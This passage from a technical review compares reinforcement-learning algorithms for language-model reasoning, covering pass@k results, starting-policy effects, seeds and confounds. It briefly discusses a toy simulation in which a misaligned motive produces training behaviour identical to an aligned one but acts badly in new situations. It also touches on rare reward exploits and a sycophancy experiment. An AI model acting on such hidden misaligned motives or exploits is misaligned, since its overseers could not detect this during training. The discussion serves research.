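The 50-point figure mostly reflects a difference between starting models. Before any of this training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.8% and the 1.5-billion-parameter model 31.2%. The 1-point figure describes the DPO variants but doesn't fit Li's reinforcement-learning runs, where, at 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored 58.0%, GSPO 39.6% and CISPO 5.2%. Khatri and colleagues chose CISPO as the most robust of the losses they tested, so its collapse here probably reflects the settings or the implementation.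 Li used the same learning rate for every algorithm, which doesn't ensure that each was tuned equally well.

The best algorithm also depended on the model. SimPO was the worst of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8%. Part of this reversal came from how SimPO's answers were formatted at the larger size, which made them unusually easy for the grading program to read. Averaging an algorithm's effect across models can therefore hide large effects in opposite directions.

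### One attempt or 256

Average accuracy can hide a change in which problems a model can solve. For a problem with success rate $p$, pass@k (the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts) is $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 0.01$, pass@256 is 92%. Raising one problem's success rate from 1% to 50% adds 49 points to its average accuracy but only 8 to its pass@256. Lowering another's from 1% to zero takes 1 point off its average accuracy and 92 off its pass@256.

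Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare six algorithms. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. ReMax uses the reward of the model's single most predictable answer as its baseline. These are the results on 821 test problems:

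| | One attempt (%) | 256 attempts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 28.0 | 69.7 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

All six algorithms more than doubled single-attempt accuracy and left pass@256 roughly unchanged. Tripling the length of GRPO training lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, more than the 2.7-point gap between the best and worst algorithms. DAPO needed three to six times as many sampled answers per batch as the others.

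Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. On the AIME 2024 test, their starting model could solve 23 of the 30 problems given enough attempts. A model trained with GRPO could solve 19, all of them among the 23. Distillation from a stronger model's answers raised the whole pass@k curve, which shows the share of problems solved within k attempts. Changing the source of the answers did more to expand what the model could solve than changing the algorithm.

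On the easier MATH-500 test, all six trained models matched or exceeded the starting model's pass@256, so the starting model isn't quite the upper bound that this conclusion suggests. Surprisingly, a KL penalty of 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy unchanged but greatly lowered pass@128.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling average can hide real gains. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned early in training to solve some problems it had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, single-attempt accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

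The paper argues that a problem with one success in eight attempts is already practically solved at pass@256, so further training on it can only narrow the range of answers. This is slightly too strong, because a problem with a success rate of 0.1% can also produce a lucky success, and its pass@256 is only 23%. But the paper's experiment supports the main idea. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO couldn't have done this, because its advantages are all zero when every answer fails. Learning from these problems requires an update that makes wrong answers less likely without comparing them with the group's average.

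*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the related point that when a model needs a new approach to solve a problem, standard training has no correct answer to reinforce. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a middle position, in which reinforcement learning mostly selects among existing solutions when the model already succeeds but may produce new ones on problems just beyond its reach. If so, how much an algorithm can add depends on how hard the training problems are for the starting model.

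### What the starting model settles

Geodesic, a research group, used toy models with three possible answers to study how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result. The group reproduced the growing lead from the three-answer example and also simulated RLOO with two equally rewarded answers that started equally likely. With small batches and a high learning rate, one of these answers gained an early lead by chance and later updates enlarged it, so identical starting points led to different final policies. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the differences between final policies.

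In another of Geodesic's simulations, three runs started with different mixtures of an aligned and a misaligned motive. Both motives led to the same behavior during training, so the three training curves were indistinguishable. In new situations, only the run that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well. Geodesic says that such simulations don't prove that language models behave this way.

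We can compare the effects of the starting policy and the update rule in the original three-answer example. The two correct answers start at 60% and 10%. When exact gradient ascent reaches 99% accuracy, the first answer has risen to 96.1%. If the two starting probabilities were swapped, it would instead fall to 2.9% by the same accuracy. With the original start and natural gradient ascent, it would rise to 84.9%. The starting policy shifts the result by 93 percentage points and the update rule by only 11.

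But the second answer ends at 14.1% under natural gradient ascent and 2.9% under exact gradient ascent, a nearly fivefold difference. An algorithm that barely changes what a model usually does can still greatly change how often it does something rare, which matters if the rare behavior is an exploit.

Brown and Young show that earlier training can shape what agents pursue, even when the algorithm and the latest reward are the same. Their agents are small networks that navigate mazes from images, not language models. Each learned with PPO to reach an object of a particular shape and color. Twelve agents had only this training, and the other 96 were then trained to reach a second object. The researchers then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first.

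The agent's choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than color. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore considerably change the agent's final preferences.

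This is direct evidence that a policy's history matters under a fixed reward, but every agent used PPO, so it doesn't show that history matters more than the algorithm. The preference for shape probably comes from the type of image network, so another architecture might generalize differently.

In language models, the starting model's effect depends on how much the starting models differ. Random rewards greatly improved one Qwen model but did little for Llama and OLMo. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) found that 3-billion-parameter models failed at its causal reasoning problems both before and after reinforcement learning, while models with at least 7 billion parameters often generalized better after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Smaller differences between starting models can have small effects. In *PRIOR* (2026), two versions of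 a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model had different supervised training before the same GRPO run, and their final accuracies averaged 69.6% and 67.5% over three seeds.

### The effects side by side

Differences are in percentage points. Where more than two versions were compared, the figure is the gap between the best and the worst.

| What varied | Held fixed | Measured | Difference | Seeds | Source |
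| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Algorithm** | | | | | |
| One component of ScaleRL | 8B model, data, reward | Fitted ceiling | within 2-point margin | 3 for the full recipe | Khatri and colleagues |
| Number format of the last layer | 8B model, GRPO-like baseline | Fitted ceiling | 9 | not stated | Khatri and colleagues |
| PPO, GRPO or DAPO | 1.5B model, data | GSM8K accuracy | 3.0 | not stated | *Comparative Analysis* |
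| Four GRPO variants | 1B model, data, reward | GSM8K accuracy | 4.0 | 2 | Hou |
| Six algorithms | 7B model, data, reward | One attempt; 256 attempts | 4.3; 2.7 | not stated | Yue and colleagues |
| **Reward** | | | | | |
| Correctness or format only | 1B model, GRPO | GSM8K accuracy | 20 | 1 and 2 | Hou |
| Which tests a program must pass | 32B model, algorithm | Coding accuracy | 0.1 | 3 | *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) |
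| **Starting policy** | | | | | |
| Worked examples in the prompt or none | 1B weights, GRPO, reward | GSM8K accuracy | 44 and 51 | 1 and 2 | Hou |
| 8B model or Llama-4 Scout | ScaleRL, data, reward | Fitted ceiling | 10 | 3 for the 8B model | Khatri and colleagues |
| Supervised data before GRPO | 7B model, GRPO, reward | Visual question accuracy | 2.1 | 3 | *PRIOR* |

The largest differences come from changing the reward or the starting policy, though some changes to each have small effects. The size of the effect depends heavily on how big a change the researchers chose to make. Replacing a correctness check with a format check changes the reward drastically, while most of the algorithm comparisons are between similar algorithms. Hou's experiments are the best guide to relative size because they varied the reward, the starting policy and the algorithm on one small model. In those experiments,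 the reward mattered about five times as much as the choice among GRPO variants.

### Tuning, chance and other confounds

Tuning can easily matter more than the choice of algorithm. In Hou's runs, results varied by 15 points across learning rates, almost four times as much as they varied across algorithm variants, so a slightly unsuitable learning rate could reverse a ranking of the variants.

Chance is harder to judge because many comparisons have only one run per algorithm. If runs of a single algorithm had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the best and worst of six would differ by 4.3 points on average, the same as the single-attempt gap Yue and colleagues found between six algorithms. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different seeds and found about twice as much variation as the usual error bar, which covers only the choice of test questions.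 Li found that a data-loading bug had made supposedly different seeds produce identical runs. After the fix, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2.0 points.

Older research had the same problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a 2021 analysis of Atari game results found that comparing average scores from five runs per game would make a useless change look beneficial more than half the time. Several well-known improvements disappeared or reversed once the analysis accounted for chance.

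Contaminated benchmarks can hide differences between algorithms as well as create them. On MATH-500, parts of which Qwen2.5 models can recite, the six algorithms each gained about 40 points and finished within 2.1 points of each other. If much of that gain comes from recalling answers in the right format, any working algorithm may achieve it. Li also found that the gap between methods depended on the test. Five methods differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K, where formatting affects the score, but by only 0.5 on harder competition problems.

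Most of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and many runs lasted between 80 and 450 steps. The differences between algorithms may look larger in small models, because small models more often fail to find any correct answer. Short runs can make the differences look smaller, because an implicit bias takes time to build up, or larger, because a difference in speed is greatest early on.

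### Beyond average accuracy

Algorithms may reach similar average accuracy but differ in other respects, such as variety, calibration, length and traits the reward doesn't target. The clearest support is the forecasting result, where GRPO's division by the standard deviation made calibration error about eight times as large but changed accuracy by only a point.

The evidence that the algorithm affects variety more than average accuracy is mixed. The six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared differed less over 256 attempts than on a single attempt, which is evidence against it. But removing the upper clipping bound helped Park and colleagues' model over many attempts and hardly changed its average accuracy. The results may conflict partly because PPO, GRPO and RLOO differ in several components, whose effects can partly cancel. Changing only one component makes its effect easier to detect,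 but researchers usually pick components that they already expect to matter.

Entropy isn't a reliable substitute for measuring variety or performance directly. In the scaling study, runs with smaller and larger batches lost entropy at nearly the same rate, but those with larger batches did much better on other tests.

The algorithm sometimes changes the length of a model's answers without changing accuracy much. In Zichen Liu and colleagues' experiments, models trained with Dr. GRPO and GRPO reached similar accuracy, but their wrong answers had very different lengths. Removing GSPO's length division, however, changed both length and accuracy.

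There is the least evidence about traits the reward doesn't target. Regardless of training method, Li's 1.5-billion-parameter models scored within half a point of each other on general reasoning tests, but those tests measure ability, not flattery or honesty. In the sycophancy experiment, the random seed alone could determine the outcome, so comparing algorithms would require many runs.

Equal accuracy can also hide the effects of a change in the reward. *Correctness vs Efficiency* varied which test cases a program had to pass during training. At 32 billion parameters, the models trained with the loosest and the strictest selections of tests solved 61.7% and 61.6% of hard coding problems. But the balance of their failures between wrong results and excessive time or memory use differed by much more than it varied between seeds.
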